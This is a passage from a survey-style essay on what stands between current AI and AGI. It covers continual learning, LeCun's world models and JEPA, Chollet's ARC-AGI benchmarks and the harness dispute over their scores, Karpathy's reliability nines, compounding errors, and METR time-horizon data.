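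Patel (2025) added a harder case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there answered that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel agreed, but thought it beside the point. Each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks that change from day to day, so nobody would pay to build a training set for each.

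Patel also saw a contradiction in AI companies paying to train models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. If models will soon learn on the job, much of that spending is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. One reply is that teaching a common program once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for browsers but not for company-specific skills, which he thinks most jobs depend on.

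In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years and would arrive gradually. He doubted that automated researchers that lack a child's ability to learn would achieve it sooner. But he also predicted that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on it, and that he would then be pointing to other things AGI still needed. This sensible admission makes his case that continual learning is the last great obstacle weaker than his case that it is the next one.

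### A score of zero

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these gaps in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their tests follow a standard theory of human intelligence and cover ten abilities, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. The tests measure whether a model can, for example, recall an address from earlier in the day or the ending of a novel draft from the day before, or lay out a balance sheet to a standard agreed that week. GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4 in the other areas. One would expect this pattern if present methods improve most abilities but not this one, or if developers had not yet tried very hard to improve it.

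Hendrycks and colleagues call memory storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck", but their scores alone don't establish that. GPT-5 fell 43 points short of the full score, and memory storage accounts for ten of those points, the largest single share but less than a quarter. The claim depends on their further judgement that a mind, like an engine, is limited by its worst part, so a system that scored 90% overall but had no lasting memory would still be badly impaired. People with very different expectations put their names to the paper, including the sceptic Gary Marcus and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture. The latest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the scores don't show how 2026 models would do.

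### Whether anyone has to solve it

Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Vinyals still listed it as missing that year, and Millidge still described it as unsolved in September. But Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that even without such a breakthrough, if developers simply keep scaling, the result will be indistinguishable from human learning.

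Longer contexts are one way that could happen. Several companies offer windows of one or two million tokens (two million is about 25 novels). A model that could keep a whole year of work in its context might never need to change its weights. But Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The computation grows quickly because a standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons.

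Notes and databases are cheaper, and a model can search them when it needs a fact or write itself a summary before its context fills up. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out why they had made it. Better summaries could fix that problem. His saxophone argument is harder to answer because some skills may be impossible to put into words, but it applies less to office work, where people already pass on a lot of what they know in writing.

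Frequent retraining is the most serious alternative. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Patel that developers could add a round of training on real work every week and eventually every day. They thought this would be clumsy but good enough until something more elegant replaced it. They gave even odds that AI would be able to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, mostly because they expected AI to have sped up research by then.

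Greenblatt replied that people and models differ here in degree. People at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to reinforcement learning. Models do this worse because they judge their own results less reliably and learn less from each one, but both weaknesses were shrinking. Developers can also compensate for inefficient learning by teaching a lesson once, at great expense, and copying it to every user.

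That last point is persuasive for skills that millions of people want, such as programming. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research suggests that progress on that kind of work is possible without human-like learning. Copying doesn't help the biologist, whose lesson is useful in only one laboratory. Regular retraining would help her only if a model could learn from the few corrections she has time to make, which again requires sample efficiency. The alternatives therefore look good enough to automate a lot of work, but it's doubtful that they can automate the remainder, which depends most on local knowledge. How much of that remainder a system must do to count as AGI depends on how strictly one reads "nearly all".

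### Models that change their own weights

Of the public attempts to solve the problem directly, those by Google researchers have gone furthest. Their Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen one. The small network updates its weights immediately when it receives surprising input. In November 2025, another Google paper proposed Nested Learning, in which some layers change quickly to take in new information and others change slowly to preserve old information. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

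The versions of HOPE ranged from 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion, nearly 800 times as many as the largest HOPE. If bigger models do forget more, HOPE's success may not carry over to models of that size. Google's tests showed that HOPE retained information better, but didn't show it learning new skills in realistic settings. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, said the work might be enough for continual learning, "but I doubt that".

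Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and probably only makes a model "forget a little bit less". He said a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from its experience and work out what problem it was facing. People still do both jobs in all present designs. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is more hopeful and thinks the field is three to five big papers away. Neither gave a calculation, but Liu did identify what those papers would need to contain.

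### What would make the obstacle look smaller

Patel has supplied a good test, which is whether an AI video editor, after six months in a job, understands the channel and its audience as well as a person hired on the same day. The employer may give the AI only the feedback they would give a person, because if engineers have to build a training set for the job, the result supports Patel's view. A model with frozen weights and a folder of notes might pass. If it did, AGI would not require continual learning, though present systems would still lack it.

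Testing Sutskever's claim requires a different experiment. A developer could leave a whole category of work out of training, teach the model something related, and measure how much it improves at the omitted work. If practice at programming contests clearly improved a model's judgement about large, messy programs that it had never trained on, he would have much less reason to call poor generalisation fundamental. Only developers can run this experiment properly, because outsiders don't know what the training included.

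Researchers would have less reason to worry about forgetting if a full-sized model could learn a dozen skills in a row, without repeating the old material, and still have the first skill intact at the end. A better score on the memory tests in *A Definition of AGI* would be weaker evidence, because a model can retrieve an address it was given yesterday from a database without having learned anything.

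Greenblatt thought in 2025 that programming agents usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting on their own, and seldom because they didn't learn on the job. A company could check by comparing an agent with two equally skilled people, one who started that morning and one who has worked there for years. If the agent does worse than the newcomer, who doesn't know the place either, something other than inexperience is holding it back. If it keeps up with the newcomer and does worse only than the veteran, Patel is right that the problem is its failure to learn on the job.

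## Why do others put world models or abstraction first?

Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Gary Marcus all doubt that scaling language models will lead to AGI, but for different reasons. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, thinks text carries too little information about the physical world. He wants systems to learn an abstract world model from richer data such as video. Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, and Marcus, a cognitive scientist, think models mostly recombine what they have seen and are bad at forming new abstractions. Solving either problem might leave the other unsolved. For example, a system that solved all of Chollet's abstraction puzzles might still be unable to load a dishwasher.

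### Why LeCun wants to predict less

LeCun made his case to James Manyika, a Google executive, in their *Learning Abstractions* (2026). He had spent at least ten years trying to make networks learn how the world works by predicting video. He reasoned that to predict well, a network would have to discover that space has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Prediction turned out to be much harder to learn from video than from text, and he admits he was surprised by how well it worked for text.

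A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary usually has only tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Nobody can do the same for video frames. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Many details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, are also impossible to predict from the earlier frames. LeCun thinks trying to predict all this is wasteful. He points out that physicists predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume, without tracking the position of each molecule.

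He wants a model that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. A system with such a model could simulate actions before taking them and plan in situations it had never encountered. He thinks a pure language model cannot do this, because it produces one token after another without searching for a good answer. He accepts that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but he calls that a very primitive search and no longer counts those systems as pure language models.

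LeCun told the RAISE conference in July 2026 that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor data (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*). He thinks this is why there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere. In April, he told an audience at Brown University that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language well (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

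This is a good explanation of why robots lag behind chatbots, but its relevance to AGI is less clear, as the two commenters who argued about robotics in 2023 found. Planning is the best link between robotics and AGI. Transformer reported that people who work on world models suspect language models are unreliable on long office tasks because they model cause and effect poorly. If so, a better model of consequences would help with office work, such as launching a product, as well as physical tasks, such as carrying a tray.

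### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

In 2022, LeCun proposed a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent an input. A JEPA predicts the embedding of what comes next without reconstructing the picture itself.

*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes a version for robots. An encoder *E* turns the present observation *o*₁ into an embedding, and a second function *g* does the same for the action *a* that the robot is about to take. A predictor *P* combines the two and outputs its guess at the next embedding. The robot acts, the encoder processes the new observation *o*₂, and training adjusts all three parts to reduce

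‖*P*(*E*(*o*₁), *g*(*a*)) − *E*(*o*₂)‖² + *λR*(*E*).

The first term is the squared distance between the guess and the embedding of what happened. A toy world with only a ball and a leaf helps show why the second term is needed. The ball moves one place to the right at every step, and the leaf jumps at random to −1 or +1. A model that must predict both will get the ball right, but its best guess for the leaf is 0, which leaves a squared error of 1 however long it trains. A JEPA's encoder can drop the leaf and keep the ball, and the error then falls to zero.

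But the encoder could also output the number 5 for every scene. The error would again be zero, and the embedding would contain nothing about the ball. Researchers call this collapse. The term *R*, weighted by *λ*, penalises it. One such penalty, SIGReg, used in *LeWAM* (2026), pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction, so it penalises a constant output, which has no spread.

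To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and predicts where different sequences of actions would lead, feeding each predicted embedding into the next prediction. It then chooses a sequence that ends close to the goal.

The main difference from predicting the next word is the target. A language model is trained to match a fixed target, the token somebody actually wrote, whereas a JEPA is trained to match the output of its own encoder, which is still learning. The encoder can therefore learn to leave out the leaf, but this also makes collapse a danger. For longer plans, LeCun would stack several of these models, with the lower ones predicting the next moments in detail and the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail.

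### What JEPAs have done so far

The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. After extra training on a modest amount of robot data, it could plan how to handle objects without being shown the particular task, but it had to search for a good sequence of actions each time, as *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) notes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the search took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a system that planned by generating pixels. That is about 15 times faster, but still slow for controlling a robot.

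Later versions are faster. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 succeeded 71.2% of the time on planning, while the newer LeWorldModel managed 68.9% at six times the speed. UniJEPA itself reached 75.8% at nearly the same speed as LeWorldModel, although its own developers made the comparison. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies the idea to driving. These are real gains, but on fairly short and specific tasks, and they are still far from the stack of models that LeCun has in mind for long plans.

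His company has published little that helps judge the larger claim. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reported that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, when it had no product and no research result of its own. A few months earlier, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model for images and text. It reportedly matched the best two-billion-parameter models with 2.85 times less decoding work, which is a gain in efficiency rather than a new ability.

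Meanwhile, models that do generate pixels have kept improving. In September 2026 the company World Labs introduced a model that generates up to a minute of video from one or more images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) claims that the model's performance rises with training compute, and says the company expects this to continue. LeCun had told Manyika that cutting video into tokens and predicting the next frames doesn't work very well. A generator can avoid part of his objection because it only has to produce one plausible future, without assigning a probability to every possible one. But a plausible video can still be wrong about what a particular push would do to a particular cup. The evidence so far supports the claim that predicting pixels takes a lot of compute much better than the claim that it can't work.

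Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States* that language models are a special case of world models, not an alternative to them, and that there is a continuous path from one to the other. The argument has some merit, because the text so far can be treated as a state that each new token changes. If Dubois is right, developers could broaden what their models predict step by step, without starting again with a different kind of system.

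LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he expects this to require "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He also dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called him "just plain incorrect" about that, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reported in December 2025. Their disagreement is mostly about terminology, and resolving it would not show whether a language model can learn to plan.

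### Chollet's definition and a puzzle

In May LeCun quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." Chollet had built a test on much the same idea in 2019. ARC Prize summarizes his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". By this definition, if two systems play a game equally well, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge is more intelligent. Skill alone proves little about intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. ARC Prize therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

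The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, with no credit for a nearly correct answer. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, with letters for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
             before       after

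Example 1    . . . R      . . . .
             B B . .      R R . .
             B . . .      R . . .

Example 2    G . . .      . . . .
             . . Y Y      . . G G
             . . Y Y      . . G G

Example 3    . P P .      . B B .
             . P . .      . B . .
             . . . B      . . . .

Test         O O O .      ?
             . . . .
             . R . .
```

In all three examples, the larger shape takes the colour of the lone cell, and the lone cell disappears. The first example also fits the rule that blue turns red, but the second contains no blue or red. The first two both fit the rule that the shape takes the colour of the cell in the top row, but in the third the lone cell is at the bottom. So the answer is three red cells in the top row and nothing else.

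No example contained an orange bar, so remembering the examples doesn't help. The solver has to combine the ideas of a shape, a lone cell and "the same colour as" correctly after three examples. Chollet restricts his puzzles to this sort of basic knowledge, which small children have. ARC-AGI-2 chains steps together, so that later steps depend on earlier ones. A comparable puzzle might recolour the shape and then turn it by an amount that depends on the new colour.

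Marcus would describe the surviving rule as one with variables. The shape takes whatever colour the lone cell has, even one the solver has never seen in that role. Traditional programs handle such rules perfectly, whereas neural networks learn them only approximately, from many cases. Neurosymbolic AI, which Marcus has long favoured, combines the two. For example, a neural network might pick out the shapes in the grid, and a symbolic program would then represent the rule explicitly and apply it exactly.

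Marcus's evidence in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (March 2026) was mainly that other people were starting to agree with him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had bet that there was another architecture to find, as big an improvement as the transformer had been. This concedes less than Marcus suggests, because someone can expect a better design, and plan to use AI to find it, without believing that the present one would fail. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus also welcomed LeCun's new company, though he doubted that LeCun was "doing world models the right way". The two approaches can be combined, as in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, which joins a JEPA to symbolic components.

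### Three versions of the test

Language models did poorly on Chollet's puzzles for a long time. When ARC Prize launched its competition in June 2024, the best score had risen from 20% to only 34% in about five years. The organisers wrote at the time that progress was slowing down, but it then sped up sharply.

| Version | Release | What the solver must do | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Infer a rule from a few grids | 34% in June 2024; over 96% by February 2026 |
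| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Combine several rules that depend on each other | 24% in the 2025 competition; 84.6% for the best commercial system by February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, after a preview in July 2025 | Discover the rules and the goal of a game by playing it | Under 1% at release; 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July; 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |

Most of the early-2026 figures come from Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches. They found that every type of system did two to three times worse on the second version than on the first, and took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in combining rules. That inference is doubtful because the designers made the second version harder specifically where existing systems were weak, so scores were likely to drop whatever the cause of the weakness.

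The survey's better evidence concerns the resources AI systems need to solve the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that the winning system in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. It had to run within tight computing limits and relied on hundreds of thousands of artificial practice puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle. People need little energy and no such practice, although the average test-taker solved only 60% of the second version.

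Some results on the first version of the test also raise doubts about what it measured. One entry scored between 20% and 34% with only 76,000 parameters, and another scored 45% with seven million. Chollet could reasonably take this as proof that size is not what matters, but it also means that a small specialised program can do fairly well on a test of general intelligence.

### One model with two scores

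ARC-AGI-3 replaced static grids with games that come without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, so solving a game with many wasted actions earns little. In April 2026, when leading models still scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

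The improvement came within months, along with an argument about how to measure it. A model plays these games through a harness, the software that controls what it sees and what it can remember. In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

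ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

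Many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW had made the same mistake, and gave 62.7% as the fair comparison, which is still eight times Sol's 7.8%. The effect isn't limited to OpenAI. With a harness built by Nvidia, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level.

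The Standard harness is better for ranking companies' models, and ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But the 99.9% score is better evidence of whether Astra can infer an unfamiliar rule, because nobody makes human players forget their reasoning after each move. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". Most of the gap between the two harnesses' scores seems to be about memory, so it supports the researchers who worry about lasting learning more than it supports Chollet.

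### Did the diagnosis fail, or only the test?

The case against the diagnosis is that Astra won efficiently. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it later acknowledged that it was wrong. Chollet defines intelligence by how little experience a learner needs, so Astra succeeded on something very close to his own measure.

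Chollet's public position has changed a lot. In 2024 he called language models a dead end and said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. In January 2025 he wrote that a system that passed ARC-AGI-1 had some real ability to adapt, though perhaps not much. By December, Chollet (2025) made the narrower claim in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". The following April, he allowed that the next rapid gain would count as real progress, and that gain later occurred.

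Astra doesn't rule out the narrower claim. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the breakthrough on the first test to systems that do more work while answering, by reasoning at length or adjusting themselves to the puzzle, rather than to larger pretraining runs. So Chollet may have been right that pretraining alone was not enough. He was much less right about what further progress would take, since the companies he criticised added the missing part themselves and kept building on language models.

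In defence of the diagnosis, ARC Prize points out that its games are small, closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. It had already warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. The efficiency figure also counts only the actions inside a game, whereas Chollet's definition includes everything a learner brings to the task. Outsiders don't know how much of Astra's training resembled these puzzles.

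LeCun can make a similar defence. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models of objects and rules and used those models to plan, which counts against the claim that language models need training for every situation. But the games take place on a grid with 16 colours, where it is possible to predict everything because there is no unpredictable detail like fluttering leaves. Success there does little to weaken his argument about video and robots.

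The result is ambiguous for Marcus. Astra wrote its notes in a private algebraic shorthand. When testers gave it a place to run code, it wrote its own tools, including a maze solver for one game and a program to check its predictions against what happened. A supporter of neurosymbolic AI could say that the network succeeded by using explicit symbols, as Marcus always recommended. But Astra wrote the symbolic part itself when it needed one, so if that counts as neurosymbolic AI, the obstacle was fairly easy to overcome. Astra did very well without symbolic machinery built in by people, if that is what the term requires.

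The speed of progress on the tests counts against the idea that models are limited to recombining. Models took more than six years to approach saturation on the first test, about eleven months to reach 84.6% on the second, and less than six months to reach 62.7% on the third. If progress had come only from developers patching one weakness after another, each new kind of puzzle should have delayed them about as long as the last. A defender of the idea could answer that companies now target these tests as soon as they appear, which would also explain the pattern.

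A better check is how models do on a new test the day it comes out, before anyone can prepare for it. Chollet still has a strong point by that standard, because models that had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared. Part of that failure came from a harness that made them forget, and nobody has worked out how much was due to the harness and how much to the models themselves. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. If it runs its next test on release day with both that harness and one that lets models remember, those first scores will be more informative than later models' scores.

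## Why do others point to reliability and original ideas?

Some researchers think the hardest part of AGI is making systems dependable over long pieces of work. A model that fails at one of ARC Prize's games loses only points, but a single wrong figure can spoil a whole tax return. These researchers mostly expect years of hard work with existing methods. Others think the hardest part is original ideas, because a scientist has to find a good question before trying to answer it, while a model playing ARC Prize's games never has to decide which game is worth playing. They think this still requires a new discovery.

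### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who put continual learning three to five big papers away, sees it as one of several missing capabilities. In October 2025 he told Patel why he expected agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, to need a decade of work rather than a year. He wanted an agent to be "almost like an employee or an intern", as Willison (2025) quoted him. He found the agents of the time good enough to use every day, but thought they lacked the intelligence, multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), skill at operating a computer and continual learning that an employee needs, according to a summary in AI Paper Delta's *Andrej Karpathy — AI Agent가 제대로 동작하려면 10년은 걸린다*. Fortune (2025) reported that he put AGI at least a decade away and warned that many companies were exaggerating what their agents could do.

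That list describes the agents of October 2025. Models have since become much better at solving unfamiliar problems, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, but continual learning was still unsolved in September 2026, according to Millidge.

Karpathy's point about reliability comes from the five years he spent on self-driving cars at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He thinks each nine takes about as much work as the one before. Tesla got through two or three nines while he was there and had more to go.

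Each nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. Going from one failure in ten to one in ten thousand takes three more nines, so by his rule the first impressive demonstration comes a quarter of the way through the work. At Tesla's pace, those three nines would take another five to seven and a half years. This would explain why someone might expect AGI to take a decade even if no fundamental idea were missing.

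Karpathy's rule rests mostly on one project, though, and AI that helps with the engineering could reduce the work each later nine takes. The number of nines a job needs also varies. A driverless car needs many because nobody can check its decision before it acts, but fewer are enough for a draft report that somebody will read. People make mistakes at work too, and AGI only has to match them. The rule is therefore a stronger reason to expect unsupervised AI to come slowly to dangerous work than to expect it to come slowly to everything.

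### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun has a mathematical argument that language models are bound to be unreliable over long stretches. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the range of correct answers, and the model can never get back. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is 1% and *n* is 1,000, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004% (one in roughly 23,000). Halving the error rate raises it only to about 0.7%.

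The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that the model can never recover from an error is doubtful. Suppose the model still makes an error on 1% of its steps but detects and repairs 95% of those errors. Only 0.05% of steps then do lasting damage, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without any is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. If it repairs 99% of its errors, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The whole improvement comes from detecting and repairing errors, since the model makes them as often as before.

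METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that time horizons seemed to have grown mainly because models had become more reliable, adapted better to their mistakes, and improved at reasoning and using tools. This is what one would expect if the reply to LeCun is correct. LeCun could answer that a system which checks and revises its work is no longer a pure language model, as he already says of systems that search through many candidate answers. But his argument would then apply to pure language models, which AI companies have largely stopped selling.

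The reply works only when the agent can tell that something has gone wrong. An agent can read the error message when a program crashes and try again, but if it misjudges what a client wants, it may hear nothing until the project is finished and hundreds of later steps depend on the mistake. Compounding errors may therefore remain a serious problem in work where feedback comes late.

### What a gap between two time horizons suggests

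METR's data offer a way to check whether failures really accumulate at a steady rate. If an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, halving over each further stretch of a fixed length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* If *T* is the 50% time horizon, the probability of completing a task of length *t* is

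2^(−*t*/*T*).

This equals 0.8 when *t* is about 0.32 × *T*, so the 80% horizon should be roughly a third of the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks. The steady-failure model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Opus 4.5 was an extreme case, but the earlier paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also found 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, whereas the steady-failure model predicts about a third.

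Opus 4.5 failed at short tasks more often than its success at long ones would suggest. This is a problem for anyone who wants dependable help with half-hour jobs, but it is also evidence against the idea that long tasks are hopeless because every extra minute adds the same risk.

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a model that lets the risk change during a task, replacing *t*/*T* in the formula with (*t*/*T*)ᵏ. The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. The table applies three values of *k* to an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

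| Value of *k* | 80% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 93 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 (many AI models) | 44 minutes | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 14 minutes | 31% |

A lower *k* means worse results on short tasks and better results on long ones. In February, Ord gave up the constant-risk model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because of Hamilton's finding. He also noted that *k* had changed little as models improved. Newer models had a lower risk of failure throughout a task, but their risk did not fall any more steeply as the task went on.

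Hamilton thinks people may have a lower *k* because they are better at correcting errors, but differences in task difficulty could also explain it. Suppose twenty of a hundred one-hour tasks require something the agent cannot do. It will probably fail those twenty early, and the eighty that remain will be easier on average, so the failure rate will fall over time even if the agent never corrects an error. If this is what happens, developers need to find and fill particular gaps in ability, and making the agent more careful will not help much. They could check by running each short task many times to see whether the agent always fails the same tasks, which would mean it lacks an ability, or fails them only now and then, which would mean it is unreliable.

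Opus 4.5 alone is weak evidence. METR thought the upper limit on its 50% horizon, more than 20 hours, was probably noise from having too little data. METR (2026) later increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and put the model's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low, human-like *k*, which would have explained the gap. But its estimated *k* was similar to that of other models, and he said he was "pretty puzzled".

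The data are even less informative about Karpathy's later nines. Hamilton's curve fits about as well as METR's but gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long, according to Ord. Hamilton calculated that telling the two curves apart at a failure rate of one in ten thousand would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's enlarged suite had 228. Time horizons therefore cannot yet show how far agents are from the reliability that much useful work requires.

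### Reliability at work

METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes real work risky. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that all of them are scored automatically and very few penalize mistakes, drawing both points from METR's own list of limitations.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives better evidence, from its own researchers' work. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would square the success rate, so agents that completed 46% of the shorter tasks would complete only 21% of the longer ones, rather than the estimated 35%. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different tasks, but it agrees with Hamilton's finding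 that length alone is not the main problem.

Agents' success rates varied widely by task, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A manager deciding which jobs to hand over to agents would learn little from the average.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that agents complete real tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular area may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a gap of at least three or four times. Naam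 also found that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

In November, Epoch ran a test similar to Karpathy's comparison with an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Together with the data from OpenAI and Google, this is strong evidence that reliability remains an obstacle in late 2026. Success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is also strong evidence that the obstacle is shrinking. On that measure Karpathy's decade looks too long, although an agent with a 46% success rate is still well short of the first nine, which is 90% reliability.

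### Benson-Tilsen's missing insights

Greater reliability would not be enough if nobody knew what to build. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen claimed that humanity does not yet have enough ideas to make AGI, though he did not claim it "super strongly". He thinks the important ideas depend largely on exceptional thinkers working out what intelligence is. Many of those insights have to come in order, because each makes the next one possible. Scaling does not supply them, since it only enlarges a method somebody has already thought of.

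Angular momentum is an example of what he might mean by an insight. It gave physicists a quantity they had not been able to think about before, whereas anyone who knows the words can combine "red" with "smaller than a microwave". A developer could test, at great expense, whether a language model could come up with a new concept like angular momentum. They would remove everything about it from the training text, leave in momentum and rotation, and see whether the model could work out the missing concept.

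Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives probabilities reluctantly. He worries that people copy one another's numbers, and that a single number mixes questions he has thought about with questions he hasn't, such as how many people will be doing original AGI research in 15 years. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a later debate with the researcher Abram Demski, he argues only that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years, which someone who gave it a 50% chance could accept. He argues this partly because he thinks people trying to reduce existential risk neglect plans that would help only if AGI takes longer.

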